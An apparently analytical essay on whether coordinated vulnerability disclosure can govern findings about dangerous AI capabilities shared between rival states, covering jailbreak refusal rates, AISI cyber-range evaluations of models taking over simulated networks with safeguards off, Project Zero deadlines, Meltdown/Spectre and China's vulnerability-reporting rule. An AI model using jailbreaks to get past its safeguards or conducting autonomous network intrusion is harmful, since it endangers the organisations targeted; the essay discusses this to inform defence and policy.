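# Coordinated vulnerability disclosure as a model for sharing findings about dangerous AI capabilities between states

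## Three kinds of finding and why borders matter

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is the practice of reporting a software weakness privately to the people who can fix it, and publishing it once a fix exists or an agreed deadline has passed. Security researchers and software companies have worked roughly this way since the late 1980s, often across borders. For example, a researcher in Germany may report a weakness to a company in California whose program is used by hospitals in Brazil. More recently, researchers have proposed something similar for artificial intelligence. They are concerned with both defects in AI systems and a newer kind of discovery, that a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a company's network with no human help.

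It is unclear how far coordinated vulnerability disclosure can apply to findings about dangerous AI capabilities. Applying it is harder between states that regard each other as rivals, as the United States and China do, and may prefer to keep what they learn secret. People use the word "disclosure" for all of these cases, although the findings differ a good deal.

### Vulnerabilities, flaws and capabilities

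A vulnerability is a weakness in software that an attacker can use. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* defines it as any condition or behaviour that lets someone break a security policy, written or unwritten. The guide comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps researchers and companies handle vulnerabilities. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix yet.

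For example, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the bug in detail. When two computers exchange data, the receiver acknowledges what has arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD's code checked that the end of each acknowledged range was plausible, but didn't check the start. An attacker could therefore send a start point about two billion positions away from the real data, far enough for the arithmetic to wrap round. The system then treated the same number as both below a gap and above everything acknowledged so far. It deleted the only gap on its list, tried to attach a new one to an entry that no longer existed, and crashed. Anyone able to connect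 to the machine could crash it this way repeatedly. OpenBSD has since patched the bug. It is the same kind of finding as a bug discovered by a person, because the error was in specific lines of code that maintainers could correct.

An AI flaw is a defect in an AI system's behaviour or safeguards that its developer could correct. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting form, uses a definition very close to CERT/CC's but extends it from security policy to policy on safety and other undesirable effects. That definition is broad enough to include incidents that have already done harm. The narrower definition is more useful for working out whom to tell, because it requires a developer who can correct the defect.

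A familiar example is the jailbreak, a way of framing a request so that a model complies with something its developer trained it to refuse. The behaviour comes out of training, so no engineer can point to a faulty line of code, as one could in OpenBSD, and developers reduce the flaw by degrees. OpenAI reported that, on a set of jailbreak tests involving forbidden hacking requests, its GPT-5.6 Sol model refused 59% of the requests and its newer Astra model refused 91.5%. That is a considerable improvement, but Astra still did not refuse about one request in twelve.

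A capability finding is evidence, usually from testing, that an AI model can do something dangerous. The model may be following its instructions without any malfunction. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) takes its working list of such capabilities from a 2023 US executive order: helping non-experts to make or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful automated cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Many of the 66 experts interviewed for the paper independently complained that such definitions are too vague. A company unsure of what counts may report far too much or nothing at all.

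A single piece of work can yield more than one kind of finding. Anthropic's researchers set their model to hunt for unknown bugs in real software, partly because a model cannot have memorised a bug that nobody had found. Each bug it finds gives a software maintainer something to fix and is also evidence about the model. Another of their tests produced only evidence about the models. The researchers asked models to write exploits, meaning working attack code, for vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, had already patched. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The result was alarming even though Mozilla had nothing left to fix. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to build exploits and combine them into complete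 attacks concerned Anthropic more than its skill at finding complex bugs.

### What a dangerous-capability evaluation is

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers ask a model to do something harmful in a setting meant to contain the harm. They give it a task, some tools and limited computing power, and record how far it gets and how often. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models' hacking abilities this way since 2023, and its account of one such test, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, is fairly typical.

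AISI used two kinds of test. In "capture the flag" challenges, the model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. These challenges test skills in isolation, so AISI also built a cyber range, a simulated company network that the model must take over from start to finish. The range has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

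A capability finding is therefore an estimate, a success rate under stated conditions. By contrast, when Anthropic's researchers sent Mozilla 112 suspected Firefox bugs, Mozilla could check each one, and all 112 were real. The test conditions can make the estimate too high or too low. AISI's range was easier than many real networks because it had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms and began with access to the network. But AISI also capped the computing budget, and the model was still improving when it reached the cap. The estimate can also go out of date quickly. Within weeks AISI tested a later version of the same model, which took over the network in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second range that the earlier version had failed to solve.

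A later example, from 1 December 2026, is AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which concerns a range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026); the median run for GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. These results call for some caution because, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, no security team was watching the simulated network and a set-up error gave the model a head start.

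AISI had also switched off the model's safeguards. This is a reasonable way to measure what a model can do, but the score does not measure what a member of the public could get from it, since they would also need an AI flaw that let them get around the safeguards. The two kinds of finding depend on each other because a jailbreak matters much more in a model that can take over a network than in one that cannot.

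Judging how worrying a score is also requires a threshold. OpenAI calls a model's hacking ability "Critical" if, without human help, it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. AISI judged that its December results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet this standard.

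### Who can act on a finding

| Finding | Who can act | What they can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | The software maker, then everyone who runs the software | Write a patch and install it | Machines that nobody has updated |
| AI flaw | The model's developer, and other developers whose models share the flaw | Retrain the model, tighten its safeguards, restrict risky accounts | New variants of the same trick |
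| Capability finding | Governments, AI developers, cloud companies, network operators, health agencies and others | Restrict access to the model and strengthen likely targets | Other models with the same ability |

Longpre and Appel stress in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that a flaw in one company's AI model is often present in others. A researcher who reports it to only one developer may therefore leave several others exposed. Still, each developer can do something about its own system.

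Capability findings are different because nobody can patch the fact that a capability is achievable. A developer can withdraw a model or limit who uses it, as Anthropic did when it first restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over the first network in 3 of 10 attempts in the same round of AISI tests in which the newer Mythos Preview did so well. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5's similar scores are a reason to think Anthropic was exaggerating. Whether or not it was, the similar scores suggest that no single company could have withdrawn the ability. In July 2026 AISI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the leading closed models on hacking tasks by four to seven months. If that estimate holds, restricting a model delays wider access to its hacking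 abilities by roughly that long.

Defenders can use the time to protect whatever the capability threatens. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that governments work out which parts of the electricity grid need strengthening, or ask companies that make DNA to order to screen for dangerous sequences. They also suggest that developers pause a release and guard the model against theft, and that cloud companies refuse to host it. O'Brien and colleagues argue that all these measures depend on hostile actors either not knowing that the capability exists or having no access to a system that has it. When AISI published the December result, it made the existence of that capability public. Defenders must now rely on hostile actors' lack of access, which may not last long.

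### The same finding serves attack and defence

Findings of all three kinds are dual use, meaning that they can help both people who want to prevent harm and people who want to cause it. A vulnerability report precise enough for a programmer to fix the bug usually gives an attacker a good start too. CERT/CC warns that telling the public about a problem without offering a remedy can give adversaries the advantage until one arrives. Jailbreak reports carry the same risk. Capability findings are less risky in one respect, since the news that a model succeeded in 12 runs out of 12 contains no instructions. But it does show others that the goal is within reach, and perhaps that the model is worth stealing.

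The capability is dual use as well. A model that can find zero-days in a power company's systems can do so for an attacker or for the company. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to hack. Carlini and colleagues attribute its skill to general improvements in coding and reasoning, which made it better at both patching and exploiting vulnerabilities. They expect defenders to gain more in the long run, as happened with earlier bug-hunting tools, but concede that attackers could have the advantage for a while.

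Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is less hopeful about the near term. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, one of the NCSC's senior technologists, argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. So far the evidence is more visible on the defenders' side. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of an operating system that much of the internet runs on, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month in autumn 2026. In November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. This is mildly encouraging, though attacks may lag behind and some may go unnoticed.

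### Why borders matter

Software and AI models spread across borders even where governments don't trust each other. When Linux developers fix a bug, they protect a bank in Shanghai as well as one in Leeds, if both install the update. If an intelligence agency finds the bug first and says nothing, both banks stay exposed. Findings about AI capabilities also matter beyond the countries that make them. A British institute tested the American Astra models, and British and American government testers together examined Kimi K3, a Chinese model, for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In each case, the people at risk include many in countries that had no part in the test.

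Governments on both sides of the rivalry are worried. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was months away. Officials told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that the rapid progress of Chinese and Japanese models partly explained the alarm. The Next Web reported that Chinese officials see Mythos as a potential weapon against their country and resent Anthropic's refusal to let China use it. Li Yan, of a state-linked research institute in Beijing, suggests in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (2026) that the breakthrough may intensify geopolitical competition.

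Shared worry alone does not give the United States or China a reason to share findings. Both keep some software flaws secret for their own use, and each could do the same with capability findings. But secrecy can also encourage theft. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, told a US commission on China that China has a further motive to steal Mythos because outsiders cannot try it for themselves.

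O'Brien and colleagues designed their proposed scheme for the US government and its partners, and one of the two conditions it can rest on is that adversaries remain unaware of the capability. They do allow for warning other governments that might be affected, and for signals that the United States will not turn a capability into a weapon. But a rival state is both a possible attacker and the government responsible for a large share of the people who need protecting, so there are reasons both to tell it about the capability and to keep the capability secret from it.

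Coordinated vulnerability disclosure works best when someone can remove the danger and everyone who receives the report wants it removed. Nobody can remove a capability, and a rival state may be pleased to learn of one. To find out which parts of the process still work when rival states share findings about capabilities, we can test each part in Chinese, American and European practice by asking who learns of a finding, when, and what they may do with it. A part passes if it gives defenders in both countries time to prepare without giving either government a new means of attack.

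## How a software flaw is reported, fixed and published

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is a compromise between two older practices: keeping a vulnerability secret and publishing all its details at once, known as full disclosure. Software companies often preferred secrecy, which spared them embarrassment and, they hoped, kept attackers from learning about the flaw. Supporters of full disclosure sometimes published working attack code as well, and sometimes did not warn the company first. They argued that customers could then protect themselves and demand a fix, and that other researchers could check the claim.

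For years nobody followed consistent rules. According to Aspen Digital, researchers posted vulnerabilities on mailing lists such as BugTraq, while some companies denied that the problems existed and others tried to punish or silence the people who found them. CERT/CC opened in 1988, shortly after the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disrupted much of the early internet. Researchers could then report flaws to a body that did not sell the software. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) summarises the centre's charter as helping experts communicate and serving as a central point for identifying and correcting vulnerabilities. Other organisations set up similar teams, and the practice eventually led to two international standards. ISO/IEC 29147 covers disclosure, including how a company receives reports and informs the public,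 and ISO/IEC 30111 covers how it investigates and repairs the problem internally.

The choice between secrecy and full disclosure depends heavily on how often two people independently find the same bug. Secrecy does little harm while the company works on a repair if rediscovery is rare, but if it is common, attackers may already know about the bug and secrecy mainly keeps defenders from learning of it. The Software Engineering Institute (2017), the part of Carnegie Mellon that houses CERT/CC, points out in the original edition of the guide that the evidence has always been thin because hidden vulnerabilities leave no public record. At that time, the institute considered documented cases of rediscovery relatively rare. The waiting period in coordinated disclosure relies on the company finishing its repair before somebody else finds the bug.

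### The steps

CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* adapts ISO/IEC 30111 into six phases, which the table divides a little more finely. In this field, a "vendor" is whoever makes or maintains the software, which may be a large company or a few volunteers.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A researcher's time, tools and test system | A suspected vulnerability | The finder stays quiet or damages a live system |
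| Private report | Affected versions, steps to reproduce the bug, likely impact | A report in the vendor's hands | The vendor ignores the report or threatens to sue |
| Confirmation | The report and a test machine | A confirmed bug or a reasoned refusal | The vendor cannot reproduce the bug or denies that it matters |
| Severity rating | The bug's likely effects | A place in the repair queue | A crude score hides a serious problem |
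| Choice of whom to tell | A list of affected products | A group of people who can help | The group omits someone who needs to prepare |
| Embargo | A promise of silence and a date | Time to work | Someone leaks the news or attacks begin |
| Patch | The faulty code | A tested update | The patch is incomplete or breaks something else |
| Identifier and advisory | The patch and an agreed description | A public notice that users can act on | The vendor fixes the bug without telling anyone |
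| Installation | The update | Protected machines | Users do not install it |

Getting a report to the right person can be difficult. CERT/CC staff have met support desks that would not help anyone without a customer number. In *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, CERT/CC considers a vendor non-responsive after at least two weeks of unanswered messages, once the agreed publication date has also passed. If no date was agreed, the finder should allow six weeks from the vendor's last reply. The finder may then publish, preferably after sending the vendor a copy a few days ahead, or ask a coordinator to keep trying to reach the vendor. A coordinator can also pass on a report without naming the finder, which is useful when the vendor has a history of threatening lawsuits.

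Once the vendor confirms the bug, it decides how urgent the repair is. Many vendors use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which turns a standard description of a bug's impact into a score of up to 10. The Software Engineering Institute warns against fixed cut-offs, such as ignoring everything below 7, because no scoring system is that precise and the scores do not always match a particular user's priorities.

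Choosing whom to tell is easy when one company wrote the software and can fix it alone. But a bug in a component of Android, the phone operating system, may need fixes from the component's developer, then Google, then the phone maker and finally the mobile network. In other cases many companies have made the same mistake, perhaps because of a faulty technical standard they shared, and each must write its own patch. In 2017 CERT/CC still regarded a group of vulnerabilities from 2002, in a protocol for managing network equipment, as the most complex case it had coordinated. Vendors and finders do not always agree on who should decide whom to tell. Under OpenAI's plan for bugs found by AI, the software's maintainers decide who learns of a bug first (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*).

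Every additional party makes a leak more likely. If each one had an independent 2% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18% for a group of ten and about 64% for a group of fifty. Communication also becomes harder, since *N* parties form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, or 45 for ten parties and 1,225 for fifty. A coordinator can reduce the number of conversations by speaking to each party separately, but may become a bottleneck. CERT/CC suggests shorter embargoes for larger groups, although larger groups also tend to need more time.

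An embargo is usually a courtesy from the finder and has no legal force unless the parties sign an agreement. If the news gets out or attackers start using the bug, CERT/CC recommends that everyone involved immediately publish whatever advice they have. A second, independent report of the same bug is also a reason to hurry. CERT/CC does not recommend punishing people who leak, but a vendor that repeatedly publishes early will probably be left out of later cases. The Software Engineering Institute compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player would gain by betraying the other once but does better by cooperating if they expect to meet again.

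A report often describes only one route to the faulty code, so the vendor's engineers look for others when they write the patch. They then test the change and package it for users. If this takes too long, the vendor can publish a stopgap, such as instructions for switching off the affected feature.

The public advisory normally carries a CVE identifier, a globally unique label that lets people confirm they are discussing the same bug. Confusion is common when several people find a bug at once. Heartbleed, for example, a 2014 vulnerability in widely used encryption software, ended up with two identifiers. Some vendors prefer to fix bugs silently and leave them out of their release notes. But installing updates takes effort, and users are far less likely to do it if they do not know what an update is for.

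Even a well-publicised patch may reach people slowly. A cloud company can sometimes update all its systems within minutes, while a car or an industrial controller may need a technician's visit. Meanwhile, attackers can compare the old and new code to work out what the flaw was.

### Why a deadline makes vendors act

Under an older version of this process, the vendor decided when the finder could publish. Google's security researchers worked this way for more than a decade before the company created Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software, including other companies' products. Project Zero (2019) describes the results as unimpressive, with many fixes taking over six months and some never arriving. This is unsurprising, since the vendor paid for the repair while its customers, who didn't know about the problem, carried most of the risk of delay.

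Project Zero therefore began telling vendors in its first message that it would publish after 90 days, whether or not they had a patch. If a vendor missed the deadline, its customers would know it had been slow. By July 2025 the team had published only 95 of 2,131 vulnerabilities without an available patch. One vendor's response became 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. These figures suggest that deadlines work, though vendors may have improved partly by delaying work on other people's reports. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors put its bugs ahead of those that arrived without a deadline.

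One objection to publishing an unpatched vulnerability is that it helps attackers. Project Zero answered that it usually disclosed only one of the several bugs needed for a complete attack, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the attack could probably have found a substitute for the published bug. That answer looks weaker now that AI models have made it quicker to find bugs and turn them into attacks. But AI also makes it riskier to keep a bug secret, because an attacker is more likely to find it before the deadline.

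Project Zero has responded by shortening its deadlines. Under the rule it used from 2021, described in its *90+30 policy*, it published the details of a flaw 30 days after the patch if the vendor issued one within 90 days of the report. On 13 November 2026 it began publishing 90 days after the report, regardless of when the patch arrives. The period will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

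The extra 30 days were meant to give users time to install the patch. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, argues that attackers can now work out a bug from its patch almost immediately, so the delay gave users a false sense of secrecy. Project Zero had also become too busy to negotiate over each case, because it was finding several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year. It is phasing in the change because vendors warned that a sudden cut would expose users while companies were still improving their procedures. Vendors also feared that engineers would neglect more serious bugs that had no deadline, and that some companies would stop trying to meet the deadline.

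Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced a similar change for the bugs that its own researchers report. From 1 January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days for the more severe vulnerabilities and 45 for the rest, instead of 90 for both. Its main reason is that if one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. The large increase in reported bugs in 2026 makes this plausible. But neither company's announcement gives a rate of rediscovery, so it is hard to judge whether 30 days is right.

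The two companies disagree on some details. Anthropic gives vendors less time when a bug is severe. Silvanovich objects that severity affects how much damage an attack would do but has no bearing on whether an attacker will find the bug. Anthropic will also wait 30 days after a patch appears before it shares full technical details, much like the delay that Project Zero has just abandoned. Anthropic's caution has some merit, since Silvanovich herself calls instant exploitation an imperfect model of how attackers behave, and a short delay may still protect users from less capable attackers.

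### Announcing a bug without describing it

In July 2025 Project Zero also began testing a way to warn people before the deadline. Within about a week of reporting a vulnerability, it publishes the vendor's name, the affected product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires, but no technical details. A typical entry shows only that Project Zero reported a vulnerability in Apple's "Image Codecs" on 30 October 2026 and that the deadline is 28 January 2027.

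Willis (2025) explains that the notices are mainly for companies that build products out of other companies' parts. A chip maker may finish a patch months before phone makers add it to their updates, leaving phone owners exposed in the meantime. A phone maker that sees the notice can ask the chip maker about the patch and set aside engineers to install it.

CERT/CC's experience suggests the opposite. The Software Engineering Institute advises finders "Don't tease," because a skilled person who learns that a feature contains a vulnerability can often find the flaw. Willis replies that everyone already expects complex software to contain bugs, so a notice adds very little. The risk depends largely on how specific the notice is. One that names only "Image Codecs" covers a great deal of code that attackers already study, whereas one that named a single function would nearly reveal the bug.

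Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, the public list of these notices, shows how much outsiders can learn, but not whether any attacker has benefited from the notices. On 3 November 2026 it listed 44 bugs still within their deadlines and six that had missed them, five of which were in Google's own Android and Pixel products. For roughly four in five of the bugs that vendors had fixed, Project Zero did not know when the fix first reached a user's device.

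A similar notice could let one state warn another without revealing anything that helps an attacker. This would be harder with a capability finding, because just knowing that a capability exists can help a rival.

### Meltdown and Spectre

Project Zero rarely extends its deadlines. Its longest extension, to 216 days, was for Meltdown and Spectre, two sets of vulnerabilities in computer processors. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. When a guess is wrong, the processor discards the result but leaves traces in its fast memory. A malicious program could use those traces to read data it should not have had access to, such as passwords. Cloud companies were particularly exposed because their customers often share a processor.

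A Project Zero researcher found the vulnerabilities in June 2017, and Google told Intel, the largest maker of the affected chips, that month. Other research teams soon found them independently, according to The Register's *Intel alerted Chinese cloud giants 'before US govt' about CPU bugs* (2018). The repair was unusually complicated because chip makers, operating-system developers and cloud companies all had to make changes. Google extended its 90-day deadline to 3 January 2018 and then to 9 January, Digital Trends reported.

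During those months Intel worked with a small group of large customers and partners. Fox Business' *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government*, which carried a Wall Street Journal report, named Microsoft, Amazon and the British chip designer ARM among them. The group also included the Chinese computer maker Lenovo and the Chinese cloud provider Alibaba.

The embargo was due to end on 9 January, but The Register wrote about the vulnerabilities on 2 January. The news spread widely the next day, and Intel brought its announcement forward. An official at the US Department of Homeland Security said that staff there learned of the problem from the news on 3 January. Rob Joyce, the White House's senior cybersecurity official, said that the National Security Agency (NSA) had not known either. Intel said that it had planned to brief the government before 9 January but that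 the vulnerabilities became public first.

Senators examined the episode at a hearing on 11 July 2018. John Thune, the committee's chair, said that only IBM had reported contacting the US government before 3 January (MeriTalk, *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy*). He added that no vendor had asked CERT/CC to help with coordination. Whatever IBM passed on does not seem to have reached the homeland-security staff who needed it. Their department's emergency response team first directed users to an advisory stating that only a new processor would fully remove the vulnerabilities, and later told them to install patches instead.

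The companies inside the group were much better prepared. Microsoft, Google and Amazon could tell their cloud customers soon after the leak that they were largely protected. DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company, was still testing a fix on 19 January, and the chief technology officer of Joyent, another competitor, complained that others had a six-month head start. A committee of the House of Representatives asked why the embargo had also left out health care, manufacturing and energy companies, according to Nextgov's *House panel probes Meltdown, Spectre embargo* (2018).

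It is unclear whether the Chinese government learned of the vulnerabilities early. Jake Williams, a former NSA employee who runs a security company, told the Journal that it almost certainly did, because Chinese authorities routinely monitor such communications. Alibaba called the suggestion that it had shared the information "speculative and baseless", and Lenovo said a non-disclosure agreement protected what Intel had told it. Security researchers had found no evidence that anyone misused the information.

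Intel had good reasons to include the Chinese companies. Lenovo could advise its customers on 3 January because it had spent time preparing, and excluding Alibaba would have left many cloud users exposed. Nextgov's *The Chinese Government Likely Knew about Spectre and Meltdown Bugs* reported that witnesses at the Senate hearing saw no good way to organise a repair on this scale while keeping the Chinese government out.

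The embargo therefore gave some defenders in both countries time to prepare, but it may also have given one government months to exploit the vulnerabilities. Intel chose most members of the group because they could help with the repair. A group chosen this way can include no governments and still favour one that can monitor its own companies or order them to share what they know. Other governments cannot easily check what that government has learned, so they have a reason to require reports by law or to spy. Both responses make companies more reluctant to include foreign partners next time. Alibaba was involved in this problem again in 2021, when one of its engineers found Log4Shell, a vulnerability in software used around the world.

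Telling the American and Chinese governments at the same time would have been fairer, but it would also have given two intelligence services early access to an unpatched vulnerability. Intel could have reduced that risk by waiting until patches were nearly ready, since a government that learns of a flaw a few days before publication has time to prepare its own networks but little time to plan an attack. Briefing both governments about a week before publication might have been a sensible compromise, although the leak shows how easily such a plan can fail.

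### What the routine depends on

Coordinated disclosure needs someone who is responsible for the flaw and can fix it. CERT/CC had no obvious party to notify when it published a warning about a vulnerability in image classifiers and similar AI systems. Developers train many of these systems by gradient descent, a standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors, and an attacker can fool any classifier trained this way with specially altered inputs. The inventors of gradient descent could not repair products that other people had built, and CERT/CC had no list of those products or their makers.

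The fix also has to remove most of the harm. During an embargo, users bear a risk they don't know about in return for being safer when it ends. The owner of a cheap internet-connected camera that cannot receive updates is poorly served by this, because attackers will learn about the bug when it is published and the owner will gain little. The Software Engineering Institute accepts that finders may sometimes have to withhold details for as long as it takes enough people to replace or repair the vulnerable systems. It would reconsider withholding them if there were signs that attackers already knew about the bug.

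The finder must also be free to publish. Otherwise, the vendor can delay a repair for as long as its customers remain unaware of the problem. Non-disclosure agreements, threats of legal action and governments that decide what their researchers may say can all take this freedom away. Project Zero has disclosed few unpatched flaws, which suggests that the freedom matters even when finders rarely use it.

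Finally, both sides must believe that the deadline will hold. Project Zero had extended its own in only 10 of 2,103 cases, so a vendor had little reason to expect special treatment. Anthropic has been more lenient. In November 2026 it acknowledged that some severe vulnerabilities had passed its 90-day limit without publication, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days. The extension may have been kind to overworked volunteers, but vendors that see deadlines slip will probably take the next one less seriously. The vendor also needs to believe that the finder will stay silent until the deadline, or it has little reason to share its progress on a fix.

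## China's rule that flaws are reported to the state

During the Meltdown and Spectre embargo, Intel chose whom to tell and planned to brief the US government only shortly before publication. Companies that sell software in China no longer have that freedom, because since 1 September 2021 the Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities (RMSV) have required them to report vulnerabilities in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) within two days. Few companies have a patch ready that quickly, so the ministry usually learns of a flaw while the product's users are still exposed.

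MIIT issued the RMSV jointly with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. *Cybersecurity 2026*, a lawyers' guide by Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), still lists the RMSV among China's current regulations. American commentators have tended to describe it as a way of collecting hacking tools, while Chinese officials describe it as a way of getting software repaired, and both accounts are partly true.

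### What the text requires

*Dragon tails*, a study for the American think tank the Atlantic Council (Scott, Brackett and colleagues, 2022), reproduces the rule's sixteen articles in machine translation. Article 7 contains the main duty, which binds "network product providers", meaning those who supply hardware or software within China. A provider that learns of a vulnerability in its product must verify the problem, assess the possible damage and report to MIIT within two days. The report must give the product's name, model and version, and the vulnerability's technical characteristics, harm and scope. Article 7 does not require working attack code, although a skilled engineer may be able to write some from a good technical description.

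The provider must also repair the flaw promptly and tell affected customers how to protect themselves. If the flaw is in a component someone else made, the provider must notify the maker immediately. These are sensible obligations, and many vendors outside China have no equivalent legal duty.

The rule sets no minimum severity, and Scott and colleagues doubt that MIIT can handle the number of reports the rule seems to require. They also find it unclear how the rule applies to multinational companies with Chinese offices, to open-source software or to researchers loosely connected with a provider. They suggest the vagueness may be deliberate, because it lets officials enforce the rule when it suits them.

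Article 9 bars people who find or collect vulnerabilities from publishing a flaw before the vendor offers a remedy. A finder who thinks earlier publication is necessary must consult the vendor and report to MIIT and the police ministry, which then decide whether to publish. This removes the threat of publication that made Project Zero's deadlines work. Officials can punish a slow Chinese vendor, but the finder cannot warn its customers.

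Article 9 also forbids finders from exaggerating the danger of a flaw or releasing tools designed for attacks. During "major national events" they need the police ministry's consent to publish anything about vulnerabilities. They may not give undisclosed details to anyone overseas except the product's provider. A researcher in Shanghai may therefore report a Windows bug to Microsoft but may not ask CERT/CC in Pittsburgh to coordinate the response, a restriction that matters most when a flaw affects many companies' products.

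The fines are small for a large company. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021), written for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, explains that a provider that breaks the rule first receives a warning and an order to correct the problem. If it refuses, or serious harm follows, it can be fined 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $8,000 to $77,000 at the time). Finders who publish illegally risk smaller fines, but the authorities can also suspend their business or close their websites. These penalties come from China's Cybersecurity Law. NIAID, an American medical research institute, hosts a translation of a version of the law dated January 2026, so the amounts may have changed since 2021.

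### Whether an independent finder must report

Article 7 of the rule requires the provider of an affected product to report vulnerabilities to the state. Other organisations and individuals who find them are only encouraged to report to state databases (Article 10) and to notify the vendor (Article 6). The text therefore does not support Schneier's claim, in *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (2021), that anyone in China who finds a vulnerability must tell the government.

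Duan and Xie list reporting by outsiders among the activities the rule encourages, separately from its legal obligations. MIIT's explanation of the rule (2021) described eight requirements for finders, which correspond to the eight clauses of Article 9. None of those clauses requires them to report. On paper, an independent researcher is therefore free not to tell the state about a flaw.

In practice this freedom is narrow. A researcher who wants a bug fixed has to tell the vendor, and a vendor that the rule covers must then tell MIIT. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a second Atlantic Council study, concludes that the result is "near total collection" of vulnerabilities discovered in China. This is probably somewhat overstated, because a finder can stay silent or report to a foreign company or volunteer project that has no obligation to MIIT.

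The rule is less clear for companies that find flaws in other people's code. A company whose product contains the faulty component arguably has a vulnerability in its own product and must report it. Many companies use the same open-source components, so this reading would cover a great deal of software. Alibaba's experience shows that it can be risky to rely on the narrower reading, under which companies need only report flaws in their own code.

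### Log4Shell and Alibaba

Log4j is a free component that records what a program is doing, and developers have built it into thousands of products. In some versions, an attacker who could get a specially written line of text into the record could make the system fetch and run code from the attacker's server. On vulnerable Minecraft servers, an attacker could do this by typing the line into a chat message. The vulnerability, known as Log4Shell, received the highest possible severity score.

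Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division, reported the Log4j flaw on 24 November 2021 to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit organisation that supports the software. He sent a description, the location of the faulty code and a demonstration of the attack. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel that the US government set up to study major incidents, Apache considered an embargo impractical because so many people used Log4j. Apache's volunteers began discussing a fix on a public website on 29 November and released a trial version of the update on 6 December.

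Three days later, a Chinese security company, BoundaryX, posted on the messaging service WeChat a partly obscured picture of an attack. The Alibaba engineer warned Apache about the post, and reports of real attacks appeared on Twitter. Apache rushed out the official update on 10 December. The board thought that BoundaryX, or someone connected with it, might have worked out the flaw from the trial version, but could not confirm this.

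According to the Chinese government, Alibaba reported the flaw to MIIT on 13 December, nineteen days after it told Apache. Later that month MIIT suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information about cyber threats. Shen reported in *Apache Log4j bug* that the company said its engineer had followed "industry norms", but that it had not at first realised how serious the flaw was and had failed to share the information in time. Shen also pointed out that the new rule only encouraged companies to report bugs in other people's software.

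It is unclear whether MIIT was enforcing the RMSV. An anonymous source told Scott and colleagues that the ministry more likely relied on a clause in Alibaba's partnership contract. The board found no public official explanation, and the Chinese government did not answer its question about a penalty. Whatever the legal basis, other Chinese companies could see that MIIT had punished a company for doing what coordinated disclosure recommends. They have good reason to treat what Article 10 encourages as expected of them.

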